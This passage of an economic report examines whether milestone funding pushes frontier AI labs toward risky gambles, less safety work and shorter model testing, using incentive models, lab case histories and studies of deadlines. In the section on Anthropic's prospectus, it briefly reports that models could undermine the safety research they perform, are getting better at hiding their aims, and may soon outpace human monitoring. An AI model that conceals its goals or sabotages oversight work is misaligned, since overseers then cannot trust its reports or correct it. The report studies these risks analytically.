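People whose pay depended only on the last ten rounds explored the most and made the highest average profits. Those on a fixed wage explored quite often but less carefully, spending less time on each decision and keeping fewer notes.

The scheme with a profit threshold is the closest to milestone funding, because the game ended halfway through for people who missed the target. This threat cut exploration from 82% of choices to 47%, and a consolation payment of $2.50 partly reversed the drop. The figures for people who ended at the school leave out those whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group with the threat alone and 27% of the group with the consolation payment. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at the end of round ten, the threat still clearly reduced the share who had found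 the school, but the benefit of the consolation payment was no longer statistically significant.

The threshold helps explain why this experiment produced caution rather than gambling. Ederer and Manso set it low enough for people to reach without exploring, and they write in a footnote that their prediction depends crucially on it. Players were in the same position as the lab whose steady plan gives 82. If they had been unable to earn 800 francs with the old recipe, more of them would presumably have left the business district, because staying would have ended the game.

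Because people were randomly assigned to pay schemes, this is good evidence that the schemes changed their choices. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, since the sessions lasted about an hour, people earned $24 on average, and a bad product harmed nobody. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* describes a repeat that began in March 2025, but it covers only the first three schemes in the table, so it does not test the threat of an early end.

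### Tolerant investors and nervous markets

Companies seem to innovate more when their investors tolerate failure. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, studied venture-backed companies that later went public. They measured each investor's tolerance by its willingness to keep funding companies that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most where the risk of failure was high. Tian and Wang conclude that this isn't only because tolerant investors choose more innovative companies.

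Their sample can't show which companies tolerant investors refused to fund. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013) argues that these would be the most radical. Suppose a project costs $10 million to start and has a 10% chance of good news, after which another $50 million would produce something worth $200 million. An investor who can stop after bad news gains $5 million on average. An investor who has promised to pay the full $60 million whatever happens loses $40 million on average, and so won't fund the project. The founder of a very radical project may therefore need an investor who is willing to stop funding it after bad news.

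Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that the right to stop becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper. This could help a new AI design if a small model were enough to show whether it worked, but much less if the lab had to pay for a full-sized training run to find out.

A project can also lose its funding when nothing is wrong with it. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) call this financing risk and show how it can arise even when every investor is rational. In their model, a company needs the same sum in each period until a buyer appears or the project fails. A buyer will offer less if the company has nowhere else to get money. Investors who expect others to stop funding the company therefore expect a lower sale price, which can be reason enough to stop too.

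A richer investor doesn't necessarily help. An investor with enough money for two periods would still refuse to make the second payment in a bad market, for the same reason as other investors. Without a binding promise, only an investor who could fund the company indefinitely removes the risk. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that a company needing $5 million per period would need an investor with $50 million to commit, if investors require a 10% return. By the same formula, a lab that needs $20 billion a year would need an investor with $200 billion, four times what Amazon invested in OpenAI. Google faces much less of this risk because it can pay for its AI research from its own profits.

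An investor can protect a company by paying more upfront, but then gives up some of the right to stop funding it after bad news. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant with one that runs on a new biofuel. Investors can safely commit all the money for the coal plant because the technology is proven. The biofuel plant needs pilot tests first, so its investors want to pay in stages, and at each stage its funding depends on market conditions. Financing risk is therefore greatest for the most experimental projects.

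Milestone contracts offer some protection, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that these contracts rarely cover more than one future financing, and that clear milestones are hard to write for very novel work. Investors who expect a shortage of money may favour more conventional projects, while in a boom they can take more risk. An earlier study by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups funded in booms failed more often, but that those that succeeded created more value and more patents.

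### When a lab would gamble

The two predictions are compatible because they apply to labs in different positions. The most important difference is probably how far each lab is from the target. Suppose a familiar method gives an average score of 75 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new method gives an average of 70 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the familiar method has a 0.6% chance of reaching 80 and the new method has a 16% chance. If the investor lowers the target to 72, the familiar method's chance rises to 93% and the new method's to 42%, so the lab's best choice switches from the new method to the familiar one.

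More time makes desperate gambles less attractive and useful experiments more so. If the steady plan that scores 75 improved by a point a month, a lab with six more months would reach 81 without gambling. It could also try a new method and still have time to return to the old one. A lab that is well short of its target with a month left doesn't have time to close the gap steadily or to go back to the old method after trying a new one.

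A lab short of cash has more reason to gamble when missing the target would close it, because a terrible model then leaves it no worse off than a fairly good one that also misses. A lab that expects to survive also has to sell whatever it builds. The gamble in the first example gives up 11 points of average score for $12 million. If each point were worth more than about $1.1 million in later sales, a lab with enough cash to carry on would choose the steady plan. But having cash doesn't guarantee good judgement. In Guedj and Scharfstein's study of cancer drugs, the small companies with the most cash pushed the weakest drugs forward.

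Competition can change the score a lab needs to get funding. If investors will fund only the leading lab, a score of 82 is worth little when a rival has 84. The second-place lab then has a reason to take more risk, while the leader can stay with what works.

| | Favours a gamble | Favours the familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | The familiar method will probably fall short | The familiar method will probably reach it |
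| Time left | Too little to improve the familiar method | Enough to reach the target by steady improvement |
| Cash | Missing the payment would close the lab | The lab will survive and must sell what it builds |
| Competition | A rival is ahead and only the leader gets funded | The lab is comfortably ahead |

A gamble in this sense differs from the patient exploration in Manso's model. A lab close to its deadline wants the plan most likely to meet the target in time, even if the plan's average result is poor and the lab learns nothing from it. Patient exploration requires enough time and money to use what the lab learns. Manso points out one case where the two are more alike. If a new method could produce a very large early success, the best contract might reward it immediately. An investor who wanted new methods could therefore set a target that old ones couldn't reach, but that would also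 tempt a lab to gamble.

### Scaling a known recipe or trying a safer design

Suppose a frontier lab can either scale up its existing recipe, by training a larger model with more data and computing power, or try a new design whose reasoning is easier to inspect. The existing recipe has the 50% annual chance of success from the earlier example and a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The new design has a 35% chance of working at all and a 0.5% chance of causing the same damage. Choosing the new design would reduce expected harm from $20 million to $5 million, but the lab earns nothing from that $15 million benefit. If the milestone pays for success within a year, the lab scales up the existing recipe.

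If scaling stops producing enough improvement to reach the target, the lab has a reason to try a new design. But it will look for the design most likely to reach the target before the deadline, which may not be the safest one. A new design may also be more dangerous than the old one, because the lab has had less time to learn how it fails. A contract that encourages a lab to take more technical risk could therefore either raise or lower the risk to outsiders.

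Infrastructure milestones probably encourage scaling. AMD's warrant gives OpenAI shares as OpenAI installs more AMD chips, so a model design that needed far fewer chips would cut OpenAI's computing costs but could delay or reduce the shares it receives. The effect may be small if OpenAI would find other uses for the chips. Anthropic can meet Google's revenue targets with any design that customers will pay for.

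Anthropic has enough cash to work on a safer design for several years without Google's next payment, although it would still need revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered. OpenAI has a stronger reason to show results soon because it needs new investors. If it expects its existing methods to impress them, Manso's theory suggests that it will favour those methods over a safer design that might take two years to prove. The threshold example suggests that OpenAI will take larger technical risks if it expects to fall behind its rivals, and it would have no financial reward for choosing the risks that are least dangerous to everyone else.

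## Does milestone funding draw effort away from safety work?

A milestone that rewards capability work takes effort away from safety work if the two compete for the same people and computers, but it can increase both if they help each other. Some safety work at frontier labs competes with capability work and some supports it, so a milestone probably changes which safety work a lab does as well as how much. Labs have weakened several safety commitments since 2023, but competition between labs explains those changes better than any known milestone does.

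### A lab with two jobs to do

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this problem. Its example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with limited time may spend more of it on basic skills and less on the other two.

A small version of the model applies to a lab. Let c be the lab's effort on capability and s its effort on safety. Each unit of capability effort earns the lab a, from milestones, sales and anything else that rewards better models. Each unit of safety effort is worth b to the lab for its own reasons, such as its leaders' beliefs or their fear of lawsuits. The two efforts together cost the lab

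½(c² + s²) + gcs

The squared terms mean that each kind of work gets more expensive as the lab does more of it. The number g measures how doing one kind of work affects the cost of the other. It is positive if capability work uses up chips and researchers that safety work needs, and negative if it makes safety work easier.

The lab expands each kind of work until one more unit costs as much as it is worth, so a = c + gs and b = s + gc. Solving the two equations for safety effort gives

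s = (b − ga)/(1 − g²)

This holds for g between −1 and 1, as long as the lab does both kinds of work. In the table, b is 1, and the reward for capability rises from 1 to 1.6, as it might when a lab signs a milestone contract.

| | Safety effort when a = 1 | Safety effort when a = 1.6 | Safety's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.27 | Falls from 50% to 15% |
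| Neither affects the other (g = 0) | 1 | 1 | Falls from 50% to 38% |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 2 | 2.4 | Falls from 50% to 46% |

The same reward cuts safety effort by 60% in the top row and raises it by 20% in the bottom row. If *a* reached 2 in the top row, safety work would stop. Safety's share of effort falls in every row, even where the lab does more safety work than before, so a falling share of the budget doesn't show that milestones are reducing safety work.

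Stronger reasons to care about safety can offset the milestone's effect on safety effort. In the top row, raising b from 1 to 1.3 would bring safety effort back to 0.67, even with the higher reward for capability.

The investor's own interest in safety matters too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer who wants both tasks done, and who therefore weakens the reward for the measurable task when the tasks compete. If the investor can measure capability perfectly and can't measure safety at all, their formula for the best reward becomes

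a = V − gW

where V is what a unit of capability effort is worth to the investor and W is what a unit of safety effort is worth. Suppose V is 1.6 and g is 0.5. An investor who gains 1.2 from each unit of safety should set the reward at 1, which puts the lab at the left of the top row. An investor who gains nothing from safety should offer the full 1.6. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the lab, so investors have less reason to hold back than the employers in the original model.

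In some cases the best contract has no performance reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this for a builder whose work is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to neglect that quality, so the customer is better off paying a fixed sum. The argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems fair to assume about researchers who joined a lab to work on safety.

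Unlike the reward in these formulas, a milestone payment is all or nothing, so its effect on effort should be strongest when a lab is just short of the target and running out of time, and should disappear once the lab has the money. The reward a also includes much more than milestones. If sales and competition alone put it at 1.5, a milestone that raised it to 1.6 would reduce safety effort only from 0.33 to 0.27.

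### Do the two kinds of work compete?

Capability and safety work compete most clearly for computing power. A chip that is training the next model can't be used to search the current one for hidden deception. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated how much computing power it would need. When a lab runs short, its managers have to decide whose experiments wait, and a team with a deadline to hit a target worth $30 billion can make a strong case for going first.

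Safety and capability work also compete for people. Someone who can work out what is happening inside a model can usually help train a better one, and few people can do either. AI is starting to ease this shortage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, citing the company's prospectus, that Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including safety research. But those models run on the same chips as the lab's other work, so the competition for people partly becomes more competition for computing power.

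Safety can also reduce sales. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A refusal like this costs a lab more when its funding depends on a revenue milestone, because a lost sale also moves the lab further from its next payment.

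There is a good case that milestone funding does not draw effort away from safety work, because a lab that makes its models more reliable can sell more of them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the company's research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as having both a public benefit and "for-profit value", which is why Anthropic keeps the work inside the company.

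Stronger models also make some safety work possible. A researcher can't study how a model hides its aims until a model exists that can hide them. Stronger models can also help protect people outside the labs. Cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The same ability would help an attacker, so this benefit depends on defenders finding the flaws first.

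Each case holds for a different kind of work. For work that improves both safety and capabilities, such as instruction training, g is probably negative, meaning a revenue milestone would encourage it. For work aimed only at safety, such as a long search for hidden deception, g is probably positive. A lab with a revenue target could therefore spend more on safety in total while doing less of the work that matters most for preventing rare, severe harms.

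Deadlines also push labs away from safety work. Interpretability research might make models much more reliable in three years, but it takes chips away from other projects this quarter. A lab with a target due in twelve months would give up those chips before the deadline and see the gain in reliability only after it.

A milestone payment can help safety work once it arrives. A lab with another $30 billion can buy more chips for both capability and safety research. The lab's managers decide whether safety researchers get any of them, because no published contract sets aside part of a tranche for safety.

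### Too little safety without any milestone

A lab may underinvest in safety even without milestone funding. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to one AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a fine or damage to its reputation, but the lab suffers no direct loss.

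The lab first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains separately with the lab over the fee, adds its own safety training if it wants to, and competes for customers. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before. The lab gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Suppose safety training would cost the lab $60 million and save ten agencies $10 million each. The training is worth doing, since it saves $100 million in all. But if the lab can bargain for only half of each agency's saving, it collects $50 million and loses $10 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for the training together, but each bargains alone.

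Tsoy derives the size of the shortfall. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the lab's training as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

where φ is the lab's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ is how well its general training carries over to each agency's particular use. If both are 0.5, the lab does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The fraction is smaller still when the lab charges by the amount of text processed, as labs often do with business customers.

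Tsoy finds that competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot helps each one take customers from the others. This extra spending can offset part of the lab's shortfall, but only for harms that an agency can reduce with its own data.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its main comparisons also leave out direct harm to consumers. The shortfall is probably larger for catastrophes, because the victims might not be customers of the lab or of any company that uses its model, in which case no fee would reflect the harm to them. The main results also assume a single lab. Competition between labs could strengthen the incentive for safety work if customers switched to safer models, or weaken it if they switched to cheaper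 ones.

This makes it harder to blame milestones for a low level of safety work. A lab with no contingent funding would still have reason to do too little of it, so a researcher has to show that the milestone made the shortfall worse.

### What the labs spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12%.

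A figure for a single week can't show the effect of a contract. Google and Amazon promised Anthropic their contingent money in April 2026, so a researcher would need the share from before April, preferably several months before, since the companies must have been negotiating for some time. The percentage also leaves out staff and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. If that includes instruction training, the share spent on safety work proper is lower than 6%.

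Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. This is a hint that competition affects how the company divides its resources, although the remark refers to three sets of measurements, only one of which covers computing.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people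 familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of a fixed amount of computing power. If a lab's computing power grows tenfold, that share falls to 2% of the total.

OpenAI has also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had been working on long-term AI risks there had left. This is one person's estimate, and some of them left because they had lost trust in the company's leaders, which budget figures would not show.

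No published contract from that period tied OpenAI's funding to a capability target, so a milestone is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave OpenAI a product that could use all of its chips, while rivals hurried to catch up. The episode is still relevant to milestones because products took priority over safety research when chips were short, which suggests that g was positive for this kind of research.

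Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong reward for the first worker doesn't distract the second. A separate safety team with its own budget follows that advice. But a lab's teams share a supply of chips, unlike the workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so the separation protects safety work only if the people who run the lab honour the budget when chips are scarce.

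### Weaker safety promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development only in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals. The revised policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

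Anthropic said that the highest levels of protection were very hard for a company to achieve alone, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. These stated reasons include both competition and a changed view of whether pausing alone makes the world safer.

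The large milestone contracts probably didn't prompt the revision, since Google and Amazon made their contingent promises two months after it. Financing may still have played a part. Anthropic closed a large funding round in the same month as the revision, and a promise to stop training under certain conditions would have made the company a riskier investment. The dispute with the US government also peaked that month. Timing alone can't show which of these pressures mattered, but the stated reasons for the revision are at least consistent with what Anthropic has done since. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has called for frontier labs to slow down, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't do so unless the rest of the industry does. Meanwhile, one outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News'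 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. SoftBank had agreed to its conditional investment about two weeks before OpenAI published the framework, but the condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure, so loosening safeguards would not have helped to meet it.

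Google is a useful comparison because no outside investor sets milestones for its AI work. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google also warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Rivalry is therefore enough to lead a lab to write such a provision, even without milestone funding. A safeguard may do little for the public if it drives customers to a less careful lab, and this is true however a lab is funded.

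Independent ratings are also weak evidence that contingent money from investors is not the main thing holding safety back. In its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. If contingent money were the main obstacle, Google and Meta should have scored higher than Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on it.

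Four companies are too few to settle the question, and they differ in their founders, products and attitudes to safety. The grades also reflect what companies disclose. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), a record of Anthropic's answers to the index's survey, includes questions about whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, so a company can improve its grade by publishing one without moving anyone onto safety research.

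### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus discusses the conflict between safety and competition more openly than most company documents. Mills reports that the company says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company also warns that AI agents may soon work too fast for human reviewers to monitor.

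That warning applies to the small model in the row where the two kinds of work help each other. There, the higher reward raises safety effort by 20% but capability effort by 40%, from 2 to 2.8. If the need for safety work grows in step with capability, the lab falls behind on safety even though it does more safety work than before.

Using stronger models for safety research may not close the gap. Anthropic warns that models used inside the company could misbehave and undermine the research they are doing. Its models have also got better at hiding their aims, so the company's ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline", according to Nolan. If an AI did safety research cheaply but couldn't be trusted to report what it found, g would look more negative than it is.

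ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before. This doesn't prove neglect, because US companies list everything that might go wrong to avoid being sued by investors over undisclosed risks. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers think could happen than of how the company divides its effort.

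The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Yet the company kept fighting the government in court after accepting Google's revenue targets in April. This suggests that b is well above zero at Anthropic, at least for some uses of its models, and that a revenue milestone hasn't overridden its other aims. But the court fight was public and may have won Anthropic some customers and recruits, whereas cutting a research team's computing budget would attract far less notice.

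Commentators disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, selling shares has affected what Anthropic says about safety, though not necessarily what it does. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus counts harms only where they might become a cost to the company. A prospectus is meant to do that, but shareholders' incentives also leave out harms that the company doesn't bear.

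*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026, in a late change to its prospectus, that it had met one of the thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The announcement is a safety warning, but it also gives investors evidence that Anthropic's research is speeding up, which the company tells them elsewhere its business depends on. Because Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to make the announcement, it is weak evidence of which mattered more.

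### What it would take to measure the effect

A researcher who wanted to know whether milestones reduce safety work would need records that labs keep private:

- Computing time and staff for capability work, overlapping work and safety work proper, week by week, with definitions that don't change.
- The date, size and exact target of every milestone, including the figures that companies black out.
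- The lab's own forecasts of whether it would reach each target.
- Requests for computing power that safety teams made and managers refused.
- Which managers' bonuses depended on the target.

Records of refused compute requests would be especially useful. They would show whether a team did less because it wanted less compute or because the compute went to others, which was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge.

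There are too few frontier labs to reliably compare those with milestone contracts to those without. Suppose a lab signs a milestone contract and its weekly computing for safety work falls from 10,000 chip-hours to 8,000, while a similar lab without a contract goes from 10,000 to 9,000. The first lab's drop is 1,000 chip-hours larger, apparently because of the contract. But with only two labs, a single resignation or product launch could explain the difference.

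A better test is to track safety work within one lab over time. If a milestone draws effort away from safety, safety work should shrink as the deadline approaches, shrink most when the lab is just short of the target, and recover once the lab has collected the money or lost its chance. Competition could also reduce safety work, but its effects should not follow the dates in a confidential contract. The test would be less clear if the lab also planned a major launch for the same weeks.

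Amazon's early payments to OpenAI in 2026 offer another way to test whether milestone funding draws effort away from safety work. If the secret milestone had been doing this at OpenAI, the effect should have ended by July, when Amazon paid the last of the money, and safety work should have increased afterwards. The extra cash could have increased every kind of work, so evidence of the effect would be safety work growing faster than capability work.

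Anthropic may soon make such a study possible. It plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to track measures such as how it allocates computing power. If these evaluators could also see the dates and sizes of Google's revenue targets, they could run the timing test on a real milestone.

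## Does milestone funding change when models are tested and released?

A payment that expires on a fixed date gives a lab a reason to stop testing in time to collect it, even if the lab would have to pay for all the harm its model did. Studies of drug regulators and biologists suggest that people do worse work when they hurry to meet a date or beat a rival, though the evidence on regulators is disputed. Outside testers of AI models often get only days to do their work, but nothing published links this to a funding deadline. Anthropic secured some of its largest investments in a month when it withheld its strongest model from the public.

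### When to stop testing

Suppose a lab has trained a model that would do $20 million of harm on average if released today. Each week of testing and repair removes a tenth of the remaining expected harm and costs the lab $1 million in lost sales. The first week removes $2 million of harm and the seventh removes $1.06 million, but the eighth would remove only $0.96 million, which is less than the lost sales. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would therefore release the model after seven weeks, with expected harm of $9.6 million.

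Now suppose an investor will pay the lab $30 million if the model is on sale by the end of week four. The lab stops testing then, with expected harm of $13.1 million. Stopping at week four instead of week seven adds $3.6 million of expected harm but saves $3 million in delay, so a payment of $1 million would have been enough to change the lab's decision. If the $30 million offer expired today, the lab would do no testing.

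The deadline affects a careful lab most. A lab that expected to pay for only three quarters of the harm would stop testing after four weeks with or without the deadline. A lab that expected to pay for half would have no reason to test, because even the first week would cost $1 million and save it only $1 million.

A deadline also changes how a lab responds to flaws found in testing. Suppose that in week four its testers find a flaw that adds $25 million to the expected harm and takes two weeks to fix. Without the tranche, the delay would cost $2 million, so the lab would fix the flaw. With the tranche, the same delay costs $32 million, so the lab releases the model with the flaw. Because testing is the last step before release, delays in earlier steps also leave less time for it. If training finishes three weeks behind schedule, the lab has one week left to test and releases the model with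 expected harm of $18 million.

A lab can make up for some of the lost time by paying for more testers. If twice as many testers could do two weeks' work in one, the lab would get expected harm down to $8.6 million by the deadline, lower than the original team would get it with no deadline. Extra testers help only when tests can be run side by side, so they wouldn't speed up a test that requires watching a model's behaviour for a month.

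### Competition without a deadline

Competition also shortens testing, by making each week of delay more expensive. If lost sales to rivals raised the cost from $1 million to $1.5 million a week, the lab in the example would stop testing after three weeks, so the tranche that expires after week four would make no difference. Releases should cluster just before a funding deadline, and the pressure should end once it passes. Competitive pressure isn't tied to a fixed date, although a rival's launch can suddenly increase it.

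*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity e is how much they would mind a rival's success, from 0 if they wouldn't mind at all to 1 if they would think it as bad as a disaster.

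Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds that amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas, starting from two teams with μ and e both equal to 1.

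| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. Doubling μ lowers it, because skill then matters more to the result than skimping on safety does. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to skimp on safety. Funding announcements and listing documents might therefore add to the risk by revealing how labs are doing, though rivals can learn most of this by trying each other's products.

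Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race with many rounds. Two teams share the income from each round and compete for a large final prize. A team that skips precautions avoids their cost and moves faster, but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. Teams copy whoever is doing well. Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way. If the risk of disaster is above 78%, teams settle on taking precautions. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both took precautions, but carelessness spreads because a careless team always beats a careful one to the prize.

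Below 33%, the teams do better on average by taking the risk. That result doesn't count the disaster's harm to anyone else, so it gives no reason to think the public would agree.

A funding deadline could make such a race worse. If only teams that skipped precautions could meet a milestone, and meeting it raised the value of the prize by half, carelessness would spread at any risk of disaster up to 85%. A deadline can also make labs rush when competition alone would not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that being first may not be worth much in AI, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A lab in such a market has little reason to rush unless a payment depends on meeting a deadline. If it does rush, its rivals may see the early launch but not the contract behind it, and speed up too.

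### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and promised in return to decide on most applications within a set time. This arrangement is unusually close to milestone funding because the agency's money depends on an agreement about speed. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems.

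The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially.

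Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in a larger study that also counted less serious safety alerts. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study contains clear errors and ignores other obvious influences on drug safety. After correcting for both, they find no statistically significant link between deadlines and later problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's reputation was at stake, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors in the earlier study. Reviewers fairly clearly approve more drugs just before a deadline, but the evidence that those drugs are more dangerous is much weaker.

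Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this dispute by studying dates with no legal or contractual significance. They find that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate is less certain than the European one.

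The result held for American drugs when Cohen and colleagues allowed for market size, so wider use alone doesn't seem to explain the extra reports. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time risky applications for December decisions. The effect was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the hurry causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they can't measure how many patients gained from getting a drug sooner. Some haste could even do good if regulators are normally too cautious.

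Regulators aren't paid to finish pending work by the end of the year. If an informal date can still have this effect, a lab's own target of launching before the end of a quarter might also shorten testing, and searching contracts for deadlines wouldn't reveal it.

### Scientists who fear losing a race

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how competition affects quality in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes scores for how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein didn't have to judge quality themselves. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract, then compared proteins near the top of the predicted range with those near the bottom.

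Scientists were 60% more likely to be racing a rival team when they worked on a promising protein than on a less promising one. They finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The lower quality might just reflect that promising proteins are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that were set up to map many proteins and cared less about publishing first. In those groups, the quality gap between promising and less promising proteins was smaller. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

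Researchers who lose a race to publish are penalized less than their haste might suggest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were 2.6% less likely to publish it, though the winners got more attention. A lab might likewise rush to earn a milestone payment it doesn't need.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by redoing structures, at an estimated $120,000 each. A lab can also repair a model after release, often for much less. But a poor protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time, whereas someone could use a flawed model to attack a hospital before the lab repairs it.

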